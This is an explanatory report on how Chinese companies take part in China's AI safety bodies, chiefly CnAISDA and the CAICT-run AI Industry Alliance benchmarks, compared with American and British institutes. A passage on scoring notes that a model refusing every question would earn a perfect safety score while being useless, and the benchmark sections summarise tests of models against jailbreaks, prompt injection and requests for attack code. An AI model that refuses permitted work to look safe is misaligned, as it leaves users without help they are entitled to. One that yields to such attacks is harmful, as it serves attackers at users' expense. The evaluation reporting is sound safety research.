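# Company participation in China's AI safety institutions, compared with the United States and the United Kingdom

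## What are China's AI safety institutions, and how could a company shape their research?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies, tests for or coordinates work on risks from advanced AI. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at a summit on AI risk at Bletchley Park in England, and by February 2025 ten jurisdictions had one. These institutes test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice launch a cyberattack. They also do safety research, help write standards and deal with their counterparts abroad. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

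China spreads its AI safety work across a party regulator, a ministry and its think tank, a standards committee, several state laboratories and a network that represents the country in talks with foreign institutes, rather than giving it to a single agency. The reasons are partly political. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai that seemed to be bidding for the role during 2024. Forming a network meant the government did not have to choose between them. Private companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI build many of the models that these bodies worry about. Their influence over what the state studies varies by body and depends on how influence is defined.

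### Who does what, and who answers to whom

Most of the bodies that deal with companies belong to one chain of command. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which handles industrial policy and technical standards, is at the top. It oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that has tested AI products since 2018. CAICT manages the AI Industry Alliance, a consortium that includes companies, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey of Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the British and American institutes. The Alliance began as a way to grow the industry. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* that a vice minister of science and technology promised in 2017 to support the Alliance in carrying out the national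 AI development plan.

The Cyberspace Administration of China is outside that chain. It regulates online content, algorithms and data, and developers must file generative AI services with it before they can legally launch them. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) places it directly under the Communist Party's propaganda department, while Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities...*, a briefing on the planned AI talks between Washington and Beijing, places it under a party commission on cyberspace. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, holds posts in both bodies, which probably explains the difference. Either way, the regulator answers to the party leadership, and the industry ministry has no authority over it.

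TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, also writes China's AI safety standards. It belongs to the official standards body but works closely with the Cyberspace Administration. In September 2025, under the Administration's guidance, it published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists AI risks and possible responses to them. TC260 had reached version 3.0 by September 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

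The state laboratories are research institutes founded or mainly funded by central or local government. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence do AI research and run platforms for evaluating models. Peng Cheng Laboratory supplies computing power and has close links to the military.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025, and its Chinese name describes it as a research network. None of its eight founders is a company. Concordia AI sorted them into universities and research institutes, state-backed laboratories, and government think tanks such as CAICT.

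None of these Chinese bodies combines skill in testing the most advanced models with the power to act on the results. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in the United States too, where CAISI tests models but cannot block a release. Because of this gap, influence over a test at CAICT and influence over a rule at the Cyberspace Administration differ greatly in value to a company.

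### What "anquan" covers

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. Chinese officials use it for AI safety, and it also forms part of the words for national security and cybersecurity, as the Stanford project DigiChina pointed out in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). In party usage, state security means first of all protecting the Communist Party's hold on power, as Hellström explains in *Security*, an entry in a dictionary of party vocabulary. Translators have to pick one English word each time, and their choices differ. The Chinese drafters of a standard for generative AI services used "security" in their English title, but CSET's translation, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, mostly uses "safety".

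The ambiguity extends to the work itself. The final version of that standard, which took effect in November 2025, requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it every month, and guard against 31 risks. Some of these risks are familiar in any country, but China Media Project found that violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list, and a set of sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. A companion draft on training data, translated in CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, puts people's physical safety and the censorship of criticism of the party under the same heading.

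Chinese AI safety work covers more than censorship. Version 2.0 of TC260's framework includes misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control over AI systems. It is harder to judge how far practice has followed. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects impressions from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. People close to the regulators told Graylin that in practice safety meant security and control of information, and he found that the leading Chinese companies mostly treated it as compliance. Concordia AI reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks, so the regulators' position may be changing.

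A Chinese company that writes test questions about Taiwan has contributed to AI safety work in the Chinese sense, but neither CAISI nor UK AISI offers companies an equivalent task. Comparing the number of standards or joint projects that companies take part in would therefore be misleading unless the comparison also considered which risk each one addresses.

### What a research priority is

A body's research priorities are the safety questions it funds, studies, tests for or turns into standards. This definition is based on what a body does because it can announce work well before doing it.

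CAICT launched its safety benchmark in 2024 with a fairly broad set of categories, but the results it published during 2025 dealt only with hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. In February 2026 it released version 2.0, which adds deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But as Concordia AI noted, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list, and it was unclear when the rest would follow. CAICT had made loss of control a priority on paper, but not clearly in its testing.

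### Five channels of influence

A company can affect such choices in five ways.

- Seats. A company can hold a place on a board, committee or working group, and the rank of the place matters. When TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory became its chair. The four vice-chairs came from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre for security evaluation. Companies can belong to a group like this without having anyone in its leadership.

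- Money. A company can pay for research, for posts or for computing power. Money can also flow from the state to the company, and then the influence may well run the other way: Graylin reports that central and local governments are seeking shares in AI start-ups, and that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned.

- Drafting. Company staff can help to write standards, guidelines and test questions. In December 2024 seventeen companies signed a set of voluntary safety commitments that the AI Industry Alliance had organised, and ten of the seventeen had input to the generative AI standards of 2025, by China Media Project's count.

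- Access to models and data. Testers need something to test. CAICT invites companies to register for its safety assessments, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes, and Elmgren and Guest suspect that companies take part in CAICT's evaluations largely because a good score impresses customers. Access gives a company bargaining power only where it can refuse. American developers can, since their agreements with CAISI are voluntary. A Chinese company cannot avoid filing with the Cyberspace Administration if it wants to launch at home, and once it publishes a model's weights (the trained parameters that make the model run) any laboratory can download and test the model without asking.

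- People. Staff move between companies and state bodies, and researchers from both sides write papers together. Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba Cloud, has since 2023 directed Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that the Zhejiang provincial government set up. In early 2026 researchers from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, a financial technology company, jointly published a security framework for OpenClaw, a popular AI agent (software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf).

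### Being present, doing the work and deciding

The existence of a channel for company influence does not show how much influence a company has. That influence can be divided into three degrees: being present, doing part of the work, and deciding what the work will be about.

Suppose a state institute is building a test suite for AI agents, and an invented company called Lanhe makes one such agent. Lanhe is present once it sends an engineer to the opening meeting and is listed as a participant. Over the next months, its staff do part of the work by writing 400 of the test tasks and running the suite on Lanhe's own agent. But the institute had already decided that the suite would cover data leaks and malicious plug-ins, and Lanhe's tasks stay within those limits. Lanhe decides part of what gets studied only if it persuades the institute to add a chapter it had not planned, such as one on agents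 that hide their mistakes from users, or to drop one it had. Outsiders would be far less likely to notice a dropped chapter.

Working and deciding sometimes overlap. Someone who writes 400 tasks makes hundreds of small choices about what a data leak looks like, and these can add up. The distinction still matters because each degree of participation calls for different evidence. A list of members proves presence, and a list of authors or drafters usually proves work. Showing that a company decided something requires knowing what the body would otherwise have done, which means having earlier drafts, minutes, or testimony from someone who was there.

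Even a change between drafts may not show whether companies influenced a standard. An early draft of TC260's technical document on generative AI mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI systems and the production of biological weapons. Elmgren and Guest found that the first draft of the national standard that grew out of the document left these risks out. The drafts alone don't show whether the omission came from companies that wanted a lighter burden, officials who cared more about content, or engineers who did not know how to test for such risks.

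Timing is also a poor guide to whether companies influenced an institution's priorities. In April 2026 TC260 listed the safety of agents among its priorities for the year, after the AI Industry Alliance had been working on the subject with companies for some time. But OpenClaw had also spread rapidly through China that winter, and the industry ministry, the emergency response team and the Ministry of State Security had all issued warnings about it. The committee therefore had enough reason to act without prompting from industry.

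### Limits of the evidence

The Chinese bodies publish little about how they make decisions, and few budgets, minutes or membership rules are available. Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, but could not find a separate staff or budget for CnAISDA in mid-2025 or establish its exact relationship to the government. CAICT has generally published its test results without naming the companies. Standards have also become harder to follow. In *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), CSET complains that China now often withholds the full text of new standards for months. China finalised two in April 2025, and by December CSET had still not seen a public copy of either.

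The bodies also overlap, so it can be hard to tell whose view a document represents. One CAICT report on AI safety had four authors, affiliated with CAICT, the Alliance, the industry ministry and the police ministry, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Many of the primary sources exist only in Chinese, so English readers depend on a few translators and think tanks who choose what to cover. Graylin's observations are useful, but they come mostly from people he does not name.

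These gaps affect the comparison unevenly because a company's role in a British or American institute is more likely to leave a public trace, such as a signed agreement or a published evaluation. A Chinese executive who talks a ministry official out of a test may leave none. The lack of evidence that Chinese companies decide research priorities is therefore a weaker reason than it seems to conclude that they don't. Western companies' influence may also seem larger than it is because more of it is on record.

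## Do companies belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association?

No company appears on any published list of CnAISDA's members. DigiChina found eight institutions listed on the association's website in February 2025, a few days before the launch. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance named the same eight in July 2026 in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”*. The table lists these institutions with the leaders named in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, AI Frontiers, October 2025). A dash means the article names nobody from that institution.

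| Member | What it is | Named leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Xu Wei |
| Peking University | University | – |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research institute | Zeng Yi |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute | – |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | State laboratory | – |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State laboratory | Zhou Bowen |
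| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under the industry ministry | Wei Kai |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Research centre under the industry ministry | – |

Yao is a computer scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Xue is a policy scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. The association's main public spokesperson is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now heads a security research centre at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues did not find her name on the association's website, however. DigiChina counted ten "experts" on the site, many with senior posts at the member institutions, but found no director listed.

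The membership lists may be incomplete. The Tsinghua institute's account of the launch, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), ends its list with "etc.", and in 2026 the institute introduced the eight names with "including". The association may have smaller members that aren't listed, but it would have little reason not to mention Alibaba or DeepSeek if either had joined.

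Industry has an indirect presence in CnAISDA through the two members that belong to the industry ministry. CAICT manages the AI Industry Alliance, and CCID coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer and colleagues call CCID the most surprising participant because it had played only a small role in international AI policy. They suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support, as it seems to do for industry associations, or to speak for AI development in a group full of safety specialists. Even if it does speak for development, it answers to a ministry, whose view of what industry needs may differ from a company's.

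### From rival bids to a network

Scholars and state institutes drove the creation of CnAISDA. At BAAI's annual conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists spoke favourably of a possible Chinese safety institute after comments from Max Tegmark, an American physicist who campaigns on AI risk. The following month, the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" at its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for several years. The party did not specify which risks it meant or commit to founding an institute, but some observers took the goal as a sign that the leadership might support one.

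Groups in Beijing and Shanghai were by then positioning themselves for the role. A Shanghai institute with a suitable name appeared in July 2024, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) followed in September. According to Beijing Normal University, the city's economy and information technology bureau supervises the Beijing institute. Its director is Zeng Yi, the Academy of Sciences professor in the table. In a speech at the United Nations that September, Zeng showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA later used. Websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute also appeared and disappeared. Yet in late October and early November, experts in Beijing were still telling DigiChina and others that China had not announced its official body.

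The United States convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten initial members. Some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting, but China had no formal place. DigiChina suggests that China was left out at least partly because it had no AI safety institute, but notes that the organisers may also have preferred like-minded governments.

A coalition settled the domestic contest. Canada, France and India had already spread the job across existing institutions rather than founding a new agency. Neither Beijing-AISI nor the Shanghai group is on CnAISDA's list, but Zeng, who directs Beijing-AISI, is among CnAISDA's leaders through his post at the Academy of Sciences. Singer and colleagues name no company among the bidders, and AI Frontiers names no company executive among CnAISDA's leaders.

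CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The Tsinghua institute counted more than 60 experts there and an online audience of over 140,000. The institute's list of organisations consists of universities, research bodies and think tanks from several countries, plus the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading AI developers, most of them American. The list includes no Chinese company. Wei Liang, a vice president of CAICT, described Chinese industry's safety work to the audience.

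Chinese companies could take part in the Paris AI Action Summit without going through the association, which represented China in talks with other safety institutes. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* reports that the start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the international pledge from the 2024 Seoul summit. Baidu and Lenovo became founding members of an alliance on sustainable AI.

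### Government support, but few resources of its own

According to the Tsinghua institute's account of the launch, the members founded CnAISDA "under the support of the Chinese government", and Fu Ying used similar words in a newspaper article. Both sources were close to the association. In July 2025, an official, Huo Fupeng, said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Huo directs the Center for Innovation-Driven Development at the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main economic planning body. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a report on the conference, describes his statement as the first public confirmation by an official.

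Huo did not say which department had given the support or whether it included money. A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had suggested that Huo's commission might be the sponsor. His appearance is consistent with that but does not prove it. DigiChina had found no clear sign that the association was a formal government office, and its legal status remained ambiguous in October 2025.

The stated purpose of the association (CnAISDA) is to represent China in dialogue and collaboration with safety institutes abroad. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no separate staff or budget, no research teams and few signs of domestic duties. They put the British institute's initial budget at £50 million a year, with more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. AI Frontiers repeated the finding in October and added that CnAISDA was not yet set up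 to do significant independent research, testing or policy work. The two publications have the same authors, so the second is an update rather than independent confirmation. In mid-2026, Asia Society reached a similar view of CnAISDA's testing role, finding that the network did not evaluate models, although several of its members did.

A seat at CnAISDA would give a company little say over research. The observers found no common fund or joint testing programme. CAICT, BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory still run their own evaluations, and a company that wanted them to study a particular risk would have to approach them directly.

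Membership might still give companies access to influential people. Singer and colleagues describe CnAISDA as a coalition that advises the government and represents the country, and they think it may be affecting the leadership's views. They point to a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The link is plausible but weak. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI that month, is not among the leaders whom AI Frontiers names, and Xi'an Jiaotong University, of which he is a former president, is not a member.

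### What the founders asked of companies

At the Paris event, CnAISDA presented an *Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development*. Its six proposals are mostly addressed to governments and the scientific community, and the document mentions companies twice. The opening paragraph lists them among those who should work together on AI safety, alongside safety institutes, international organisations, civil groups and individuals. The fourth proposal calls for research institutions, enterprises and governments to share more information and cooperate on safety standards, regulation and research. The founders did not ask companies to submit models for testing, publish the results or pay for research.

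Other proposals could substantially affect companies if governments acted on them. The first is that the international community should be able to stop dangerous models from spreading and operating. The third is to set early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Someone would have to test companies' models against these thresholds, and the founders did not say who. They may have left out such details because they were writing for an international audience.

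Tegmark made the most direct demand on developers at the launch. He argued that powerful AI systems should be rigorously evaluated for safety before deployment, citing how governments handle medicines and nuclear plants, and he wanted companies and governments to work together more closely.

Fu Ying, by contrast, used her newspaper article to defend open-source AI, which many leading Chinese developers release. She accepted that open models may be more vulnerable to misuse but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. She was answering Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI scientist who has warned that open release of increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe. There is no evidence that any company asked her to do this. Still, CnAISDA's best-known advocate defended a practice that matters commercially to Chinese developers, without their needing to be members.

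### The 2025 plenary and the work of 2026

CnAISDA's first major public activity after Paris was a three-hour plenary on development and safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025. According to Concordia AI, none of the conference's main forums or plenaries had been devoted to safety before. The speakers included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who often warns about AI risk. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. His warning mattered more than most conference speeches because CAICT tests models and helps write standards.

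Companies were involved mainly as signatories. At the plenary, the organisers released a revised version of the AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that companies first made through the AI Industry Alliance. CAICT and the Alliance ran the website for the new version and collected examples of company practice, while CnAISDA provided a prominent place to announce the revision. Concordia AI writes that people from industry also took part in the plenary, but the speakers it singles out are academics, officials and the heads of ministry think tanks.

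A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening workshop on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure at the same conference. Four academic bodies, three of them at Tsinghua, co-hosted it. More than 70 people attended from universities, think tanks, enterprises and research institutions in China and abroad, including members of delegations from the United States, the United Kingdom and several other countries. Tsinghua's institute does not name the enterprises, so it is unclear whether any major Chinese developer attended.

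The named speakers all came from member institutions. Yao presented a Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks and the automated evaluation of advanced models. He divided the risks into misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". Xue spoke about assessing national AI capabilities, and his colleague Xu Wei spoke about benchmarks. Xu Jia, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, described a model for grading the maturity of an organisation's safety capabilities. The participants discussed what role AI safety research institutions should have, which CnAISDA's founders had left fairly open.

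In the same report, the Tsinghua institute says that CnAISDA will continue to "advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation" and promote standards. These aims are broader than those in the account of the launch, which focused on representing China abroad. But the research presented was by Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the report mentions no staff or funds for CnAISDA. CnAISDA may be starting to coordinate some research, but its members still appear to do the work and choose the topics.

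The association's diplomatic role also became less distinctive that summer. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Graylin and colleagues describe its programme as mainly training and infrastructure for developing countries. The new organization is unlikely to replace technical contacts between safety institutes, but it gives China a much larger body for AI diplomacy, and Xi Jinping personally supports it.

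As of mid-2026, CnAISDA had no confirmed role in the AI dialogue between China and the United States. The two presidents discussed the dialogue at their Beijing summit in May, but only the Chinese side announced it as a formal outcome. Asia Society argues that any agreement would need technical advice from CnAISDA, CAISI, the Frontier Model Forum and the companies that build the models. Chinese developers could then contribute directly. Asia Society also says that pairing CAISI, an American agency, with CnAISDA, a Chinese network, would be difficult in practice because CnAISDA cannot evaluate models itself and none of its experts has formal authority to negotiate.

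### Did the organisers leave companies out on purpose?

Chinese organisers often include companies in bodies of this kind, so their absence from CnAISDA is unlikely to be an oversight. Alibaba and Tencent were among the six founders of the World Internet Conference when it became an international organisation in 2022, according to China Daily's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). In October 2023 Alibaba Cloud and Huawei helped start a committee on AI security governance within the China Cyberspace Security Association, as Gao reports in *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee*. BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory were also founding members of that committee. When CnAISDA launched in February 2025, it included both laboratories but neither Alibaba Cloud nor Huawei.

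If the organisers left companies out deliberately, their likeliest motive was diplomatic. They wanted foreign safety institutes to accept CnAISDA as a counterpart, and universities and state laboratories were closer than Alibaba would have been to the American and British institutes, which are government offices. American sanctions may also have been a concern, because several large Chinese technology companies are on US restriction lists and their membership could have complicated contact with American officials. Sanctions can't have been decisive for long, though, because the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade with the organisations it names, in March 2025, and BAAI is still a member.

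All of this is inference from the membership list. Singer and colleagues attribute the network's form to competition among institutes and do not report any decision to exclude companies. The organisers also left out Beijing-AISI, a specialist safety institute, so absence from the list does not by itself indicate distrust.

The other explanation is that companies had no reason to seek a seat. For research, this explanation has stronger evidence, because CnAISDA had no visible money or testing programme to influence. Companies could already deal with CAICT through the AI Industry Alliance, and Asia Society thinks that CnAISDA has good relations with the leading Chinese developers even though they are not members. Both explanations could be true, since the organisers may have wanted academic and official members, and companies may not have minded. In either case, companies' absence from CnAISDA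 is only weak evidence that they lack influence over Chinese safety research.

Asia Society thinks the dialogue with Washington could push China to concentrate the testing of advanced models in a smaller group of CnAISDA's members and give that group more authority. Its members would then choose which dangers to test for in companies' models, so companies would have much more reason to want to join.

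## What do companies do in the AI Industry Alliance?

Unlike CnAISDA, the AI Industry Alliance consists mostly of companies. They sit on its committees, enter models in the safety tests it runs with CAICT, and help build some of those tests. Because CAICT manages the Alliance, a company's influence there depends largely on how much CAICT takes the company's views into account.

### A state project with company members

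Four central agencies led the group of institutions that founded the Alliance in October 2017: the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. CSET, which studied the Alliance in 2021, describes such alliances as a common tool of the Chinese state. China had 190 industry alliances for AI by 2019, twice as many as in 2017. A government sponsor typically sets up an alliance, supports it financially and supervises its decisions. Local governments sometimes gave companies an incentive to join. Hangzhou, for example, reserved certain research subsidies for firms in the city's technology alliance.

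Elmgren and Guest found so much overlap between the work of CAICT and the Alliance that they described the two together. A ministry testing laboratory within CAICT does some of the technical work, and its website is a subdomain of the Alliance's. A company that enters an Alliance safety test is in practice dealing with CAICT, a ministry think tank.

CSET's count of the members is out of date, because it uses a list from March 2020, before DeepSeek existed. CSET copied the list from the Alliance's website and researched each organisation using corporate websites, news reports and commercial databases. The Alliance claimed 630 members but named only 567. CSET classed 511 of them as companies, 31 as academic institutions and 21 as government entities, which leaves four unexplained. Nearly 70% of the companies were diversified firms, such as Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, that had other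 businesses besides AI. The other 158 sold only AI products or services, and most of these were start-ups or small firms.

Members had one of three ranks: vice-chair of the board, board member or ordinary member. State-owned companies and government bodies made up nearly half of the vice-chairs, 19% of the board members and 9% of the ordinary members. The Alliance formally described itself as "driven by the market and dominated by companies", but CSET thought it reasonable to assume that its activities followed the central government's priorities, possibly even where industry had different ones. The Alliance had argued that authoritative third parties such as itself, rather than private companies, should lead work on standards for AI chips. However, CSET accepted that state-owned firms do not follow every order from above, and vice-chairs such as China Mobile and ZTE had their own products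 to sell.

CSET also found that the state sometimes used the Alliance to choose which firms to favour. The Alliance held national competitions whose finalists typically received millions of yuan in venture capital, along with tax benefits, research subsidies and office space. iDeepWise, a company that makes "brain-inspired" AI, won the medical AI competition in 2018. It received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund, together worth about US$4 million. Such a sum would matter little to Alibaba, but a young company might depend on it and so have good reason not to quarrel with the people who run the Alliance.

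The membership has probably changed a lot since 2020, but in late 2024 Elmgren and Guest still cited CSET's figure of more than 500 members. They also reported that CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations by March 2024. These organisations included Zhipu and MiniMax, so the newer developers were at least taking part in CAICT's tests.

### The safety committee

In its early years the Alliance organised conferences, training and competitions. In 2019 it drafted a pledge for the AI industry, which included the principle that AI systems should be safe and controllable. Its more specialised safety work began later. In October 2023 it announced a "Deep Alignment" project, in which members would work with CAICT on aligning AI systems with human values. The project was supposed to produce a practical guide, databases and testing tools, but Elmgren and Guest could not find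 any of them a year later.

The Safety Governance Committee has been more productive. It worked with CAICT on the safety benchmark described below, and CAICT and Concordia AI used the committee to collect examples of how developers manage the risks of their most advanced models. CAICT also drafted the AI Safety Commitments of December 2024 through the Alliance.

At least one company has had a senior place on the committee. *专家会员* ("Expert members"), an undated online directory of security specialists, lists Bao Chenfu of Baidu as a vice-chair of the committee's expert panel. Bao also chairs Baidu's own security technology committee. The post gives Baidu some rank in a body that helps to design tests of Baidu's products. His profile does not describe what the panel decides or whether it can overrule CAICT.

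### How a model goes through the tests

The AI Safety Benchmark is a bank of test questions. CAICT and the Safety Governance Committee produced the first version, which had 400,000 questions in Chinese covering text, images and video. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, states that more than 30 organisations joined in launching the benchmark, and that it now has over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods. The report does not list the organisations or describe what each one did. The companies involved may have written thousands of questions or done little more than lend their names, though some probably did part of the work.

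The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, a different centre under the industry ministry, has invited companies to take part more openly. It advertised for companies and experts to help build its own safety benchmark, according to BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, and complained that existing frameworks did not meet the needs of safety governance. CAICT has a possible rival within its own ministry, and a company that disliked one benchmark might work on the other instead.

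CAICT publishes a notice for each round inviting developers to register, and many do so hoping for a score that will impress customers. CAICT can also test open models without their developers' help. The first round included Llama 2, whose American developer, Meta, probably did not register.

The questions mix concerns that are familiar abroad with others that are particular to China. In 2024 CAICT sorted them into three groups. Social ethics covered bias, insults, public morality, and mental and physical health. Data security covered personal privacy and company secrets. The third group, "bottom lines and red lines", covered politically sensitive and illegal content. A subcategory on "AI consciousness" tested for "anti-human inclinations" and for what Elmgren and Guest translate as "appeals for rights". The Chinese words for "rights" and "power" sound the same, and the infographic they were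 reading contained other typing errors, so CAICT may have meant that a model was seeking power. Elmgren and Guest thought "rights" more likely. Safety researchers would worry about the two behaviours for quite different reasons, and an outsider cannot be sure which one CAICT was measuring.

CAICT gave each model in the first round two scores. The responsibility score is the share of questions that the model answers accurately and appropriately. The safety score also counts questions that the model refuses to answer. A model that answers 700 of 1,000 questions well, refuses 200 and answers 100 badly would score 70% for responsibility and 90% for safety. A model that refused every question would score zero for responsibility and 100% for safety, so a customer who saw only the safety score could not tell that the model was useless.

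At the end of a testing round, CAICT publishes results and may issue certificates. At this stage, companies are only test subjects. They may have influenced the questions or scoring rules beforehand, but there is no public sign that they take part in grading.

### The main rounds

CAICT has published results roughly every quarter since April 2024. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared three Chinese safety benchmarks in his ChinAI newsletter (*Abandoned?*, 2025) and found that only CAICT's had been regularly updated. The table shows the rounds with the most detail available. A dash means that the published accounts don't give the number of models.

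| Round | Subject | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | Harmful, biased or sensitive answers | 8 | Two scores per model, without names |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | Resistance to attacks such as prompt injection | 16 | No scores attributed to companies |
| First quarter of 2025 | Hallucination | – | Results on hallucination only |
| July 2025 | Security of coding models | 15 | Nine of the 15 at medium risk |
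| First quarter of 2026 | Agents that run on a user's own device | – | Little harmful content, but many failures to refuse unsafe tasks |
| June and July 2026 | Coding models, smartphones, agents and platforms | – | Certificates and results to follow the tests |

The first round was small, testing eight models on 7,343 questions in 12 categories, from ethnic bias to dangerous chemicals. Five of the models came from Chinese companies: Alibaba, 360, Zhipu, Baichuan and SenseTime. Two came from BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, state laboratories that also evaluate other developers' models, and the last was Llama 2. From August 2024, CAICT made the tests harder by adding attacks such as jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around a model's safeguards.

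In a July 2025 round of tests, CAICT assessed 15 open models that write computer code: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as "controllable", three as low, nine as medium and two as high. According to CAICT, the test set had more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages. CAICT built the items from fragments of open-source projects and combined them with 13 methods of attack.

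Full results followed in November. AI Safety in China reported that people without expert knowledge could get working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm unmodified. The models refused fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks. When testers supplied existing code and asked for a malicious version, the models resisted 53.7% of the time. Western institutes also worry about models producing attack code, so this round is more useful for a comparison with CAISI and UK AISI than a test of political content would be. CAICT also published these findings even though they were unwelcome news about three of China's leading developers.

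CAICT ran a separate hallucination test, also on 15 models. Each model made false statements more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. CAICT puts the rate above 30% for models that also handle images.

In one test, Ant Group, which develops AI itself, worked with CAICT to examine another company's model, DeepSeek's R1. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and they found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning. ChinAI reports that they called this a "new type of content security risk". Ant Group may also have helped to choose the topic, since examining the reasoning as well as the final answer was a fairly new idea, but it isn't known whether Ant or CAICT proposed the test.

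In March, CAICT invited companies to register for the first batch of tests of 2026, planned for June and July. The tests fell into five categories, and ChinAI gave an example from each: the security of coding models, the trustworthiness of platforms for developing models, the safety of AI smartphones, automated tests of agents, and how much of a coding task an AI system can do by itself. Most of these tests cover products that companies sell. AI Safety in China reported in the spring that the Alliance was also testing cloud providers that offered the agent OpenClaw and collecting examples of good practice from them. A cloud provider could therefore contribute an example of good practice and then face a test based on it.

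### Results without names

CAICT usually says which models or companies took part in a round, or how many, but not who got which score, so outsiders can work out little about each company's results. In the coding test, for example, four of the 15 models were rated below medium risk. Alibaba had nine models in the test, so even if all four of those were Alibaba's, at least five of its models posed a medium or high risk. Zhipu and DeepSeek had only six models between them, and either company could have done well or badly. The two high-risk models could have come from any of the three companies.

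CAICT doesn't say which model received which rating, so customers can't avoid the two worst models. Anyone can download and test the 15 models, which are open, but outside researchers can't compare their findings with CAICT's rating of a particular model. The lack of names also makes it hard to follow a company's progress from one round to the next. CAICT has reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 showed a "200% surge" in harmful output under attack, but because the model wasn't named, its developer faces no public pressure to explain the result.

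Certificates make the picture more one-sided, because companies can advertise good results and keep quiet about bad ones. In March 2024 a Chinese technology site announced that a Baidu Cloud product had reached the "Highest Level!" in a CAICT assessment of knowledge management. That assessment did not test safety, but companies have the same incentive with safety certificates. Over time the public would see mostly successes, even if CAICT graded every model fairly.

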